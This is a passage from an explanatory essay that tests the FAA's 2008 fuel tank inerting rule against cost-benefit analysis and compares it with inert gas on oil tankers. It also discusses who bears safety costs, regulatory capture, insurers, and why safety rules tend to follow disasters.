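It added $292 million for the flights people would not take after a disaster, bringing the loss to about $1 billion per explosion. Preventing 1.52 explosions would be worth about $1.5 billion without discounting. Most of that benefit was more than a decade away, and discounting at 7% reduced its present value to $657 million.

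The present value of the costs was $1.012 billion: $436 million for retrofits to passenger aircraft, $539 million for new passenger aircraft and $37 million for new cargo aircraft. Installation made up less than two-fifths of the cost for passenger aircraft. Fuel made up a quarter, because the system adds weight and draws air from the engines. Airlines would also have to replace the membranes that separate out the nitrogen.

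Passengers would hardly notice their share of the cost. Before discounting, the system costs about $7 for every hour a protected passenger aircraft flies, or five cents for each of the 142 people on board. It lowers each person's risk of death by about four in a billion per hour, which is worth two cents at $5.5 million a life. Including the avoided losses of aircraft and travel brings the benefit to a little over three cents, so the protection is still worth less than it costs by the FAA's own measure.

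### Why the FAA went ahead

The FAA argued that for such rare events one should consider the whole range of outcomes, not just the average. Its simulations gave a 23% chance that the benefits would exceed the costs (26% elsewhere in the same document). The agency concluded that the right policy was to remove a substantial risk of catastrophe. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Aviation Administration* (2008) repeats the 23% figure, but GAO, Congress's audit office, was checking only whether the FAA had followed the required procedure.

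The rule had only a 23% chance of producing benefits greater than its costs, which is a weak argument for adopting it. Each prevented explosion was worth about $430 million in present value, so the rule would usually have to prevent three to pay for itself. It was expected to prevent an average of 1.52, with about a 22% chance of preventing none. That average already includes the unlikely cases in which the rule saves several aircraft.

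The FAA could have defended the rule as insurance, which people buy even though it costs more than it pays out on average. A family insures its house because a fire would ruin it. A billion-dollar accident would be terrible for the victims but would not ruin the United States, so this reasoning supports a small premium over the average loss, but probably not 50%.

The agency also pointed out that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented the in-flight loss of one aircraft with 190 people on board by 2012. But airlines had until 2014 to fit the system to half their aircraft, so an explosion in 2012 would most likely have struck an aircraft without it.

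The executive summary calls further explosions "virtually certain". That is fair without any new measures, when 3.64 explosions are expected. But SFAR 88 halves that number, which lowers the chance of at least one explosion by 2042 to about five in six.

The cost-benefit numbers had more influence on the exemption for existing cargo aircraft. Retrofitting them would have cost $110 million and prevented an estimated 0.064 explosions, on aircraft carrying very few people. Yet the rule covers new cargo aircraft, at a cost of $17.5 billion per death prevented. The FAA reached that figure by dating the average accident to about 2060, long after the aircraft would have left service. Using 2022, the date it chose for new passenger aircraft, lowers the cost to about $1.5 billion per death prevented, which is still far too much to justify on safety grounds.

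### How much depends on the inputs

The table changes one assumption at a time. The FAA published the results for the value of life, for SFAR 88 at 25% and 75%, and for the 3% discount rate. The other results are the FAA's figures scaled in proportion. All amounts are in millions of 2007 dollars.

| Assumption | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA's main case | 657 | 1,012 | −355 |
| $3 million a life | 469 | 1,012 | −543 |
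| $8 million a life | 828 | 1,012 | −184 |
| Today's official value, $9.1 million in 2007 dollars | 910 | 1,012 | −102 |
| One explosion per 60 million hours | 1,095 | 1,012 | +83 |
| One explosion per 140 million hours | 469 | 1,012 | −543 |
| SFAR 88 prevents 25% | 989 | 1,012 | −23 |
| SFAR 88 prevents 75% | 330 | 1,012 | −682 |
| SFAR 88 prevents 90% | 131 | 1,012 | −881 |
| Discount rate of 3% | 1,141 | 1,509 | −368 |
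| Airbus retrofits at $600,000 to $1 million each | 657 | 1,300–1,540 | −640 to −880 |
| No benefit from lost travel | 406 | 1,012 | −606 |

The rule's costs are in 2007 dollars, so the benefits must be too. Prices rose by about 55% from 2007 to 2025, which makes today's $14.2 million equivalent to $9.1 million in 2007 dollars. Using the unadjusted figure would wrongly make the rule look worthwhile. At a 7% discount rate, the adjusted value still leaves the rule about $100 million short of breaking even. The value would have to reach about $10.6 million in 2007 dollars, or $16.5 million today, for the rule to break even at that rate. At a 3% rate, the $9.1 million value produces a small surplus.

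Discounting made little difference here, though critics often blame it when a safety rule fails the test. The benefits are much larger at 3% than at 7%, but so are the fuel and maintenance costs, which also come in later years, so the net loss is almost the same. In 2023 the White House budget office replaced both rates with 2%, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes. It withdrew the change in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. A 2% rate probably wouldn't have made the rule pass either.

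The accident rate mattered much more. At the FAA's first proposed rate of one explosion per 60 million hours, the rule would have passed the cost-benefit test. Airlines wanted a rate of one per 140 million, which comes from dividing 430 million hours by the three explosions at Manila, New York and Bangkok. The FAA objected that many of those hours came after 1996, when new safety measures were already reducing the danger.

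Its final figure of one per 100 million was a reasonable compromise, but three accidents are too few for a precise estimate. A true rate anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times that rate could have produced three explosions by chance. The disputed rates of one in 100 million and one in 140 million both fall well inside that range. The corresponding benefits run from about $140 million to $1.9 billion.

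The estimates of retrofit cost differed by at least as much. The FAA put the initial cost at $110,000 to $250,000 per aircraft, while Asian airlines cited European figures of $600,000 to about $1 million for an Airbus. The FAA's estimate relied on a new kit from a group of suppliers that had a patent and working prototypes. The FAA also assumed that mechanics would get faster with practice, so that by 2017 the job would take half as many hours as in 2010. If the European figures were right for Airbus aircraft alone, the total cost would have been 30 to 50% higher.

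Airlines also wanted to count the revenue they lose while an aircraft is in the hangar. The FAA rightly refused, because passengers would fly with a competitor, but it was less strict about benefits. Nearly two-fifths of the $657 million in benefits was income the aviation industry would otherwise lose when frightened people stopped flying after an explosion, an estimate that drew on a study of airlines in Taiwan. Those people would spend much of the money on something else. Some would drive, which is more dangerous, so the lost travel does harm, but the industry's lost income is a poor measure of it. Without this item, the rule does considerably worse on the cost-benefit test.

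The FAA cited the Avianca bombing in support of the rule but left sabotage out of the benefits. The NTSB wanted the benefits to include protection against bombs and missiles. Airbus thought this benefit would be small, and American airlines disputed that inerting would have saved the Avianca flight. To close the $355 million gap between costs and benefits, inerting would have had to save about 0.7 airliners from sabotage by 2042, in addition to preventing accidents. That seems too many to expect for the American fleet alone, since only one of the explosions the FAA discussed was such an attack, and it happened in Colombia.

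The rule probably cost more than it was worth in dollars, but modest changes in the accident rate or the effect of SFAR 88 could reverse that result, and no analyst could have determined either one in 2008.

### Could the money have saved more lives elsewhere?

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis point out that money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. Society could therefore save many more lives for the same money by moving it from the least cost-effective measures to the most cost-effective.

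The FAA estimated that its rule would cost $10 million for each death prevented, after subtracting the value of the aircraft and the lost travel. If the average victim would have lived another 40 years, that is $250,000 per year of life, about four times the 1995 median adjusted for inflation. By this standard the rule was expensive but far from the worst.

Waycaster and colleagues compared safety rules for different kinds of transport between 2002 and 2009. The fuel tank rule was one of the FAA's three most expensive.

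| Transport | Deaths per billion passenger miles | Cost of new federal rules per death that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 0.038 | $31 million |
| Buses | 0.26 | $69 million |
| Private cars | 9.09 | $0.15 million |

Cars are about 240 times as deadly as airliners per mile, yet regulators spent about 200 times as much per airline death as per car death. This suggests that Americans demand more safety when someone else is in control. It cannot show that the spending was wasteful, because nobody knows how many deaths the rules prevented, and the comparison divides the cost by the deaths that still happened. By that measure, a rule that prevented nearly every death would look like very poor value. The study also examined two airline accident investigations and two car recalls, and found that the investigations cost less per expected death prevented.

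A more practical weakness in this defence is that the FAA cannot redirect the money to crash barriers or vaccines. If it decides not to make airlines spend a billion dollars on nitrogen, the airlines or their passengers keep the billion. The argument is stronger within a single industry, since airlines have limited engineers and hangar time. FedEx made this point when it told the FAA that money for safety was finite.

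Graham, in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, says cost-benefit analysis can also help a safety rule survive. He worked on regulation at the White House from 2001 to 2006, and says that even in a pro-business administration, good numbers helped to protect or advance valuable rules, including limits on diesel exhaust. He is defending his own record, but the argument is convincing, since an official who wants an expensive rule needs evidence to show colleagues who oppose it. The FAA went ahead on fuel tanks despite weak numbers, so a poor result evidently did not automatically block a rule.

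### When the accident record is thin

*Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation* (Aiken and Brumbaugh, 2023) describes how American transport agencies usually calculate benefits. The analyst counts past deaths from the hazard, estimates the share that the measure would have prevented, and multiplies by the value of a prevented fatality. Aiken and Brumbaugh, who work for the Department of Transportation, note that the method is hard to apply to dangers that have not yet killed anyone.

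Environmental regulators face less of this problem. For a chemical that causes cancer, they measure how much of it people are exposed to and multiply by the risk per unit, often without being able to identify any victims. The FAA did something similar. The airlines claimed that two-thirds of explosions happen on the ground, because two of the three had, but the FAA rejected this and used the share of time that tanks held flammable vapour in flight. It still needed the three accidents to estimate the overall rate, because nobody had a good way to predict how often sparks would occur.

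This uncertainty can make a rule look better or worse than it is. Regulators tend to study a hazard soon after it has killed people, when the recent record may be worse than the long-run average. So the lack of accidents shows that the FAA's figure of $657 million was unreliable, but not whether it was too high or too low.

A good safety record is also an obstacle to new safety rules. In *Harsh Truth*, Voss (2012), then head of the Flight Safety Foundation, argued that no major American airline had had an accident in over a decade, so the FAA could not justify even sensible changes such as better training. It had relied instead on voluntary programmes, which a cheaper competitor could ignore.

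This is a flaw if the good record is due to luck, or to voluntary measures that airlines might drop, because the estimate is then too low. If flying has become safer for lasting reasons, a further rule will save fewer lives and the low estimate is correct. For fuel tanks, the FAA sensibly refused to treat the quiet years after 1996 as evidence that the original danger had been small.

The test works worst when an agency treats an unknown benefit as zero. In 2013 the FAA declined to require flight recorders on small turbine aircraft, The Air Current reports, because it had no way to estimate how many lives the data would save. The recorders would have cost about $180 million. At that year's official value of preventing a death, they would have needed to prevent about 20 deaths over their working life to justify the cost. The FAA could have asked experts whether 20 was plausible, which is much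 easier than predicting the exact number. It could have asked the same kind of question about smoke detectors in cargo holds, which it rejected on cost before a fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in 1996 and killed 110 people.

### Are early cost estimates too high?

Fuel tank inerting became much cheaper once the FAA's engineers relaxed the oxygen target, and home sprinklers became much cheaper once they could share a house's cold-water pipes. When the U.S. Department of Transportation proposed the fuel tank rule in 2005, it acknowledged that people had originally thought inerting "prohibitively expensive".

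The early estimates for both fixes were based on the cost of equipment that existed or that engineers already knew how to build. Analysts can hardly do otherwise, but the result applies only to one design, not to the whole idea. The 2001 working group was right to reject the systems it priced, but it would have been a mistake to stop looking for others.

Once a cheap design exists, regulators can also underestimate its cost. The FAA's cost estimate rose from $808 million in the 2005 proposal to $1.012 billion in the final rule, although the later estimate covered fewer retrofits and fewer years. Part of the increase came from including Boeing's new aircraft, which the FAA had first left out because Boeing planned to fit the system anyway. Fuel prices had also doubled, and replacing the membranes on a small airliner turned out to cost at least $30,500, not $5,275. However, competition from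 new suppliers cut the price of a retrofit kit for a small airliner from $105,000 to $77,000.

We can't tell from these examples how large the bias usually is, or even whether early estimates are normally too high. We remember the fixes that became cheap because those are the ones people adopted. Dudley and Mannix, two former federal officials quoted in The Air Current, say agencies rarely check whether their estimates of costs and benefits were accurate. Until they do, a sensible response to an expensive fix is to set a date for estimating its cost again.

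### Tankers by the same arithmetic

BP's engineers published figures in 1972 that let us apply the test to oil tankers. For a large crude carrier worth £15 million, the system cost £150,000, plus £1,500 a year in repairs. At the old loss rate of one tanker in 1,500 a year, fire would cost the owner of such a ship an average of £10,000 a year.

Over a 20-year working life, discounted at 7%, the expected loss of the ship comes to about £106,000, while the inert gas system costs about £166,000. Counting only the value of the ship, an owner would have lost money on the system even if it prevented every fire.

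But inert gas also shortened each discharge, by about eight hours on the *British Skill*. Spreading the £15 million over 20 years at the same 7% rate makes eight hours of the large ship's time worth about £1,300. If the large ship saved as much time as the *British Skill*, five discharges a year would have closed the gap. This calculation leaves out the value of saving crew members' lives and cargo, preventing damage to ports and slowing rust in the tanks.

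This estimate is rough because the loss rate comes from older and smaller ships and includes some fires that inert gas could not have stopped. Still, it suggests that inert gas on a large steam tanker was worth its cost by the early 1970s, when every known system for airliners cost many times more than the harm it would prevent.

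## Who pays for a safety fix and who gains?

The tanker calculations based on BP's figures counted only the owner's potential losses. Society gains from a fix if it costs less than the total losses it is expected to prevent, but an owner has a financial reason to buy it only if it costs less than the owner's share of those losses.

Suppose a $1 million fix would prevent an explosion that otherwise has a 0.5% chance of happening during a ship's life. The explosion would cost the owner $50 million and other people $300 million, including the value of the lives lost.

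| | Owner alone | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the ship explodes | $50 million | $350 million |
| Expected loss, at a 0.5% chance | $0.25 million | $1.75 million |
| Cost of the fix | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gain from buying it | −$0.75 million | $0.75 million |

The fix is worth having, but the owner doesn't buy it. Economists call the $300 million an external cost because it falls on people who have no part in the decision. At these odds, the fix would pay for itself if the owner's total loss from an explosion reached $200 million, which would require the owner to bear only half of other people's losses.

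A side benefit can also close the gap, as BP found when it adopted inert gas to reduce rust. Marine Link's *Mobil Oil Retrofits Tankers With Coppus Inert Gas Systems* reports that in 1974 the equipment maker Coppus was promoting a combined inert gas and ventilation system that made tanks safe to enter in hours instead of days. The article puts the cost of a 200,000-tonne tanker's time at $35,000 to $50,000 a day. At the lower figure, saving 22 days over the ship's life would close the $750,000 gap.

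### Making the owner pay

Courts can make owners bear external costs by awarding damages, but the awards may cover only part of the harm. An American Airlines DC-10 crashed near Chicago in May 1979, killing 273 people. *Insuring Aviation Safety*, an opinion article in the libertarian magazine Reason, put the liability claims at about $100 million, or roughly $370,000 per death. Even doubled to allow for inflation up to 1993, that is less than a third of the $2.5 million value the Department of Transportation placed on preventing a death that year.

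A legal cap on damages weakens the incentive further. If the law limited the owner's liability in the example to $100 million, the owner would stand to lose $150 million in all and would still not buy the fix. Owners can also limit their liability by putting each ship in a separate company, which has little left to claim once the ship is lost. Devanney adds that they can spread the remaining loss by dividing the company among many investors.

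Owners who expect to pay for a spill seem to do more to prevent one. When Devanney wrote, 99.5% of tankers had a single engine and propeller, so one breakdown could leave them adrift. BP and ConocoPhillips built tankers with two of each for the route from Alaska to the American west coast, well above what the rules required. Devanney says they expected the courts and their customers to hold them accountable for a spill there.

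Shipyards face much less pressure of this kind. In the typical contract that Devanney reproduces, the yard repairs defects found in the first 12 months but accepts no responsibility for damage they cause. He contrasts this with aircraft makers, which give a full warranty for five years, share the cost of replacing the main structure for 12 years, and can be liable for the consequences of a bad design. These obligations may partly explain why Boeing decided to fit inerting to all its new aircraft before any rule required it, although Boeing also knew the FAA was planning one.

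### Fixes that customers cannot see

An owner could recover the cost of a fix by charging more for a safer service, but only if customers can tell that it is safer. The FAA applied this test when it decided which operators its 2008 fuel tank rule should cover. It left out private operators, who could choose to accept the risk, but kept commercial charter flights, because their passengers could recognise the danger no better than airline passengers could.

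Experts can miss a danger too. In 1986 Devanney inspected a British-built supertanker, the *Windsor Lion*, found nothing suspicious in its classification records and recommended buying it. The engine room turned out to be in very bad condition. Four times in under two years, a broken valve left the ship without power for 10 to 12 hours. His company kept this quiet and sold the ship to Iranian buyers in 1988. Two days after the handover, the boiler exploded and the chief engineer died of a heart attack.

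The paper *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers* explains that oil companies vet the tankers they hire because they want to limit their liability and protect their reputations. But vetting can reward keeping quiet about problems. Devanney says a company would rather hire a poor ship with no reported problems than a good one with some, because nobody could then accuse the company of having known about the ship's problems.

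If customers can't see a safety fix, the first firm to buy it has higher costs than its rivals but doesn't attract more customers. Even a firm that already has the equipment may save money by leaving it unused. The FAA noted that airlines could switch off the inerting systems Boeing was fitting to new aircraft unless a rule forbade it. Doing so could have saved an airline much of the cost of running them.

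The FAA did not say that any airline planned to do this, but tanker owners had done something similar. Gensen, who joined a maker of inert gas systems in 1966, recalls in LNG Industry's *Smit Inert Gas* that many insurers in the 1970s offered discounts for tankers with the equipment. More owners installed it, but many did not run it.

### When one party pays and another benefits

Under one common kind of charter, the shipowner provides a seaworthy tanker and the customer pays for fuel, port charges, loading and discharging, according to Shipping Today & Yesterday's *Owned and Chartered Oil and Gas Tankers*. An owner who installs an inert gas system under this arrangement pays for it, while the customer benefits from the faster discharge. The owner can recover the money only by negotiating a higher charter rate.

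A well-paid charter can also make repairs look expensive. The *Amoco Cadiz* and its three sister ships had cast iron bushings in their steering gear instead of the bronze specified in the design. By Devanney's account, Amoco replaced the iron on two of the ships, which were barely earning enough to pay for their fuel and so cost little to take out of service. It did not replace the iron on the other two because Shell was hiring them at $28,000 a day. In March 1978 the steering gear of the *Amoco Cadiz* failed while the ship was carrying a set of bronze bushings as spares. The ship ran aground in Brittany and spilled 267 million litres of oil.

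An owner who expects to sell soon has little reason to spend money for the next owner's benefit. According to Devanney, the Irish inquiry into the *Betelgeuse* explosion found that Total and its classification society both knew how badly the ballast tanks had corroded. Total did nothing because it intended to sell the ship.

Landlords and aircraft leasing companies pay for safety equipment that protects tenants and passengers, so both may have a reason to neglect it. But the split between landlord and tenant can't be the main reason most American homes have no sprinklers. Sprinklers are far more common in large apartment buildings, where most people rent, than in houses, where most people own, though building codes explain much of that difference.

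### Owners who choose their inspectors

Devanney thinks shipping has a deeper problem than external costs, because the people who set and enforce its standards compete for business from the people they regulate. He asks readers to imagine a builder who could choose and pay the firm that inspected his buildings, with each firm writing its own building code. Classification societies work in much this way. They call the shipowner "the Client" in their paperwork and promise in their contracts to keep what they learn confidential.

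He argues that giving one classification society a monopoly under each flag would not solve this, because an owner could still switch societies by changing flags. Flag states also compete for ships, and a government that wants the income needs little else to become one. What a country pays towards IMO's budget also depends largely on the size of its fleet. In 2003 Panama provided 19.1% of IMO's income and the United States 3.6%.

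*Marine insurance now and in the future*, a lecture from the late 1980s, supports part of this. The lecturer, Nunn, was a London insurer who also sat on the board of Lloyd's Register, one of the main classification societies. He said that some owners had changed societies because the societies' requirements differed, and that the societies were competing with each other just as insurers were. He also pointed out that the flag states whose fleets were growing had the worst loss records. That is weaker evidence, since a flag state that attracts old ships will have more losses even if it inspects them well.

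Defenders of the system can reply that tankers have become safer. Devanney expected this argument when he revised his book in 2007, because there had been no enormous spill for about four years. He credited vetting by oil companies, inspections by port states, better navigation, inert gas and luck, but not flag states or classification societies. That is unfair in the case of inert gas, because although the United States acted first, the worldwide requirement was an IMO rule that flag states and classification societies had to apply.

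Devanney also predicted that standards would keep falling and gigantic spills would follow. Insurance prices suggest otherwise, at least for tankers trading to the United States. Liability insurers used to add a pollution surcharge to each voyage there, which cost some owners up to $500,000 a year for a medium-sized tanker. TradeWinds reported that 2017 would be the fourth year in a row with no surcharge. But the US Coast Guard inspects foreign tankers itself, so the improvement is compatible with his view that port states do the useful work.

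His strongest comparison is with dry bulk carriers, which use the same flags and classification societies but get far less attention from oil companies and the public. He counts 54 deaths in tanker accidents and 463 on bulk carriers from 1995 until he wrote, in fleets of about the same size. The figures come from different sources, and a cargo such as iron ore strains a hull in ways that oil does not. But a gap that large suggests the system performs poorly when outsiders pay little attention to it.

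Competition between classification societies can also help a fix get adopted. In the early 2000s, Devanney's company built tankers with inert gas in the ballast tanks, which added less than $400,000 to the cost of one of the ships. Lloyd's Register refused to approve the arrangement. Devanney then offered to move at least one more ship to the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) if it would approve the arrangement, and ABS agreed. Marine Link's *ABS Guidance for Ballast Tank Inert Gas Systems* (2004) reports that ABS was the first society to publish a standard for such systems. Other societies followed.

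Devanney got a safer ship by using the same threat he condemns other owners for using. Competition gives owners what they want, and he wanted inert gas partly because it had stopped the rust in his older ships' ballast tanks. Owners who see no such gain will use that competition to avoid the expense.

### Did the industry capture its regulators?

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its best-known form in 1971. It holds that a government agency tends to end up serving the industry it regulates. A safety rule puts its costs on a few firms, each with enough at stake to hire experts and attend every meeting, and spreads its benefits over millions of people. Fuel tank inerting was worth only about three cents an hour to each passenger, an amount few people will write to a regulator about. The agency also depends on the industry for technical information, and its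 staff may hope to work there one day.

Regulatory capture can produce rules as well as block them. Devanney observes that shipowners seldom resist tougher standards for new ships if their existing ships are exempt, because the exemption makes the old ships more valuable. The tanker rules of 1971, 1974 and 2016 applied only to new ships. This pattern fits Devanney's explanation, but regulators may have exempted existing ships simply because retrofits cost more.

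In 1979 Reason called the FAA the "captive" of the aviation industry. The agency had to promote aviation as well as make it safe, and it let the industry's own staff check much of the design and maintenance work. The fuel tank working groups are a better test of industry influence, because their assumptions are on record. Industry employees chaired the 2001 group, and its optimism about SFAR 88 made inerting look less useful.

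But the strict oxygen limit came from the FAA's instructions, and the systems cost far more than they were worth even on favourable assumptions. A regulator with no ties to the industry would also have rejected them. The industry may have had more influence on which alternatives the group failed to look for. The FAA allowed the group to argue for a higher oxygen limit, but airlines and manufacturers had little to gain from finding a cheaper way to regulate themselves.

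By 2008 the FAA was willing to overrule the industry it regulated. The airlines' association and Airbus asked it to withdraw the proposed rule, and several airlines wanted more research first. The FAA refused and imposed the rule, even though it estimated that the costs would exceed the benefits. It gave way on some points, such as dropping a retrofit requirement for auxiliary fuel tanks, few of which were still in service. It also said that research with industry engineers had made inerting "vastly cheaper than originally thought". A research group without those engineers would have been more independent but would have known less about how to fit the equipment into an airliner.

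### When insurers correct the problem

Reason called for Congress to close the FAA and hand its safety work to a non-profit body of the kind insurers had set up to test electrical goods. It argued that insurers would lose their own money if they let standards slip. The same principle had guided boiler insurers and the first register of ships, which London underwriters largely controlled from 1760.

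Nunn describes faults in the early registers. The underwriters kept their book secret from non-subscribers, so shipowners started a rival one. The registers later began to grade ships by age and where they were built. A ship that lost the top grade could never regain it, however well its owner maintained the ship. Age is still a crude guide to danger. Ships more than 25 years old make up about 35% of the fleet and were involved in 41% of incidents in 2024, according to gCaptain.

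Insurers eventually charged tanker owners extra for not using inert gas. According to Riviera's history of explosions, underwriters at Lloyd's imposed a surcharge of 0.1% a year on the largest tankers that lacked it. *Tanker-insurance costs to increase*, a July 1980 report in New Zealand's *The Press*, says premiums could rise by 20% for many owners. The two figures agree if hull insurance cost about 0.5% of a ship's value each year. The head of the International Chamber of Shipping, which represented owners, supported inert gas but complained that the insurers' wording showed they did not fully understand the practicalities.

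A 0.1% surcharge on BP's £15 million tanker would have cost £15,000 a year. Avoiding it for 20 years was worth about £159,000 at a 7% discount rate, while the inert gas system cost about £166,000. On a new ship, avoiding the surcharge would therefore have nearly paid for the system, and the time saved in port would have covered the rest.

The incentive was much weaker for old ships. In the first half of the 1980s, after tanker prices had collapsed, Devanney and his partners paid $45 million for eight very large tankers that had cost the oil companies more than $500 million. Many tankers of that size already had inert gas. For one without it, a 0.1% surcharge would have been about $5,600 a year if the insured value matched the purchase price, while installing inert gas would have cost more than $600,000 at BP's figure of 1% of the original price.

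The insurers also acted late. Their increase came more than ten years after the explosions of 1969 and about two months after the SOLAS rule for new large tankers took effect. Their most useful contribution may have been checking that owners used the equipment. Gensen recalls that from 1981 large ships had to install and run inert gas systems to qualify for insurance.

### When insurers do not

Insurers can change prices quickly when a danger is obvious. During the conflict around the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the extra premium for passing through rose from 0.25% of a ship's value to about 10% in early June, according to one shipbroker's estimate in S&P Global. But tank explosions and huge spills are much rarer, and Devanney points out that luck affects which ships have them, so an insurer needs many accidents before it can tell good ships from bad ones.

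Competition also makes it hard for insurers to charge enough. Nunn said that London insurers took four years to raise hull premiums to a better level, then lost nearly all of the increase in less than a year. In 1992 insurers also introduced a clause that let them demand a structural survey before renewing cover, according to Marine Link's *Inspection Crackdown Planned By Ship Insurers*. But stricter terms meet resistance, and *The Institute Time Clauses-Hulls 1/11/95* (Allen, 1995) describes threats from three shipowners' organisations over a new set of standard clauses.

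A hull insurer pays only for the ship, so even with perfect information it would not charge for the external costs. In the example at the start, it could offer a discount worth at most $250,000 over the ship's life for a $1 million fix.

Deaths and pollution come under separate liability insurance, which shipowners buy from mutual clubs that they control. The clubs have given safer designs a small discount. In 2006, owners paid 10.5 cents a ton for each voyage to the United States by a tanker with separate ballast tanks and 11.9 cents for other tankers, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs' *2006 Oil Pollution Surcharge US Voyages*. The difference saved the owner of a 60,000-ton ship $840 a voyage. The clubs also buy reinsurance together, and West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025 26* lists the cost by type of ship and tonnage, so an owner who puts inert gas in the ballast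 tanks gets no discount on that part of the bill.

Insurance can also make people less careful. Nunn quotes a history of Lloyd's that describes captains in 1740 leaving the protection of their convoys to race to market because they were insured against capture. Samuel Plimsoll, who campaigned for safer British ships in the nineteenth century, thought owners' ability to insure themselves was the greatest threat to safety at sea. Devanney agrees with the sentiment but can't see how to act on it. A port could hardly prove that an owner had secretly insured a ship, and a ban on liability insurance would leave the victims of a one-ship company with nobody to compensate them.

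## Why do rules tend to follow disasters?

When owners and insurers don't bear the full cost of an accident, a safety measure may not be adopted until a government requires it. Critics say governments wait until people have died. In June 1996, six weeks after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed, Mary Schiavo, the inspector general of the U.S. Department of Transportation, told Congress that people called the FAA "the tombstone agency" because "they wait for a major loss of life before making a safety change".

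According to *Tombstone Agency*, a page on the phrase's history, James King of the NTSB had already used it in 1977 about his own board. He wondered whether the board had to wait for an accident before it acted.

### The case against the FAA

Washington Monthly made a similar charge in 1979 and gave the DC-10 as one example. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario and cut most of the controls, though the pilot landed the plane. The NTSB urged the FAA to order a repair on every DC-10. The FAA instead accepted a promise from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to modify the aircraft. In March 1974 a door blew off an unmodified Turkish Airlines DC-10, and 346 people died near Paris.

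Defenders of the FAA reply that flying is already so safe that new rules rarely look worth their cost. Voss argued this in 2012, and Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood told Claims Journal much the same that year. The FAA had just exempted cargo airlines from new limits on pilots' working hours. The limits would have cost those airlines up to $300 million over ten years. LaHood asked them to comply voluntarily, but none agreed.

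Cost-benefit analysis can also make a careful agency look like a tombstone agency. The FAA valued the benefits of its fuel tank rule at $657 million and the costs at $1,012 million. It based the accident rate largely on three explosions. If the estimated rate had risen in proportion to the number of explosions, a fourth would have raised the benefits to $876 million and a fifth to $1,095 million, and the rule would then have passed the test because more people had died. An agency that works this way treats accidents as evidence about the size of a risk. That doesn't excuse the FAA's handling of the DC-10, because the accident over Ontario had already shown what was wrong with the door.

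Woolard's undergraduate history thesis, *Divided by Design* (2026), argues that learning from accidents made flying safe, with an independent investigator finding the causes and a separate regulator turning the findings into rules. The accident rate fell after Congress set up the two agencies, but jet engines, radar and better training spread over the same decades, so the timing can't show how much the agencies contributed.

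### Why people live with a known danger

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). One covered the 1966 disaster at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of mining waste slid onto a school and nearby houses, killing 144 people. Local officials had written to the coal board about the danger years earlier. Turner called the period before a disaster its incubation. Warnings build up during this time, but they are scattered among different people, contradict what an organisation believes about its risks, or get less attention than a more familiar problem. A fix can therefore exist for years without anyone connecting it to the danger. After the disaster, people see the warnings as a pattern and change their beliefs and rules.

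In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people can notice a warning and still accept it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing seven people, hot gas had damaged booster rocket seals on several shuttle flights. The design allowed for no such damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and engineers and managers gradually accepted more of it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It implies that a fix will go unused because each safe outcome seems to show that nobody needs it. Engineers were already working on a better booster joint while the shuttles flew with the old one.

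In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined why some disasters change policy and others don't. He described "focusing events" as sudden, rare, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. They draw attention to a problem, but they have the most effect when an organised group already has a proposal ready. In 1990, a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, Congress passed an oil pollution law it had argued about for more than a decade.

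In Birkland's theory, an existing fix has the best chance of being adopted after a disaster, because its supporters can act while people are paying attention. But the available fix may have faults or address a different problem. The 1990 law required double hulls, which created the ballast spaces that Devanney now wants owners to inert. After TWA 800 exploded, many people suspected a bomb, so the government first addressed airport security.

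Trevor Kletz, who worked as a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, argued in *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) that organisations have no memory. People remember accidents, but they eventually leave, and their successors drop precautions whose purpose nobody explained to them. Kletz advised companies to write the reason for a precaution next to the instruction. His argument implies that organisations can abandon a fix they have already adopted, and that a fix needs a rule, or at least a written reason, to outlast the people who remember why they wanted it.

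If Turner is right, sharing data could get a fix adopted before anyone dies, but under Birkland's theory the data may achieve little until a disaster makes people look at it.

### How many recommendations does the FAA adopt?

The NTSB judged the FAA's response acceptable for 80.5% of the recommendations it had issued since 1974, according to Barrage's *Is Regulatory Rulemaking State-Contingent?* (2014). Half the cases closed within two years, and the average case took three. These times include cases where the FAA refused, which the NTSB often keeps open for years in the hope that the FAA will change its mind.

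Washington Monthly gave a lower figure of 72% for 1967 to about 1979. The magazine treated a single year's record as more revealing, with 56 of the 71 aviation recommendations from 1977 still awaiting action in mid-1978, but these were only 6 to 18 months old, and most would still have been open given a typical wait of two years. Its better evidence of slowness was a 1975 finding by Congress's audit office that the FAA took an average of 24 months, and sometimes more than five years, to issue a rule after approving work on it.

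The percentages also give every recommendation equal weight, whether it adds a paragraph to a training manual or a nitrogen system to every airliner. Elwood Driver, the NTSB's vice chairman in 1979, said that most of the recommendations with the slowest responses concerned crash survival. But some refusals look reasonable. The FAA declined to require wingtip cameras to prevent collisions between taxiing aircraft because it thought the small benefit did not justify the cost.

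Barrage, an economist, used the two agencies' separate roles to test whether the FAA makes fewer safety rules when airlines are struggling. This is usually hard to study because a slump may also change which rules people propose. But the NTSB bases its recommendations on accidents and does not have to consider cost, so a slump should affect the FAA's responses but not the NTSB's recommendations.

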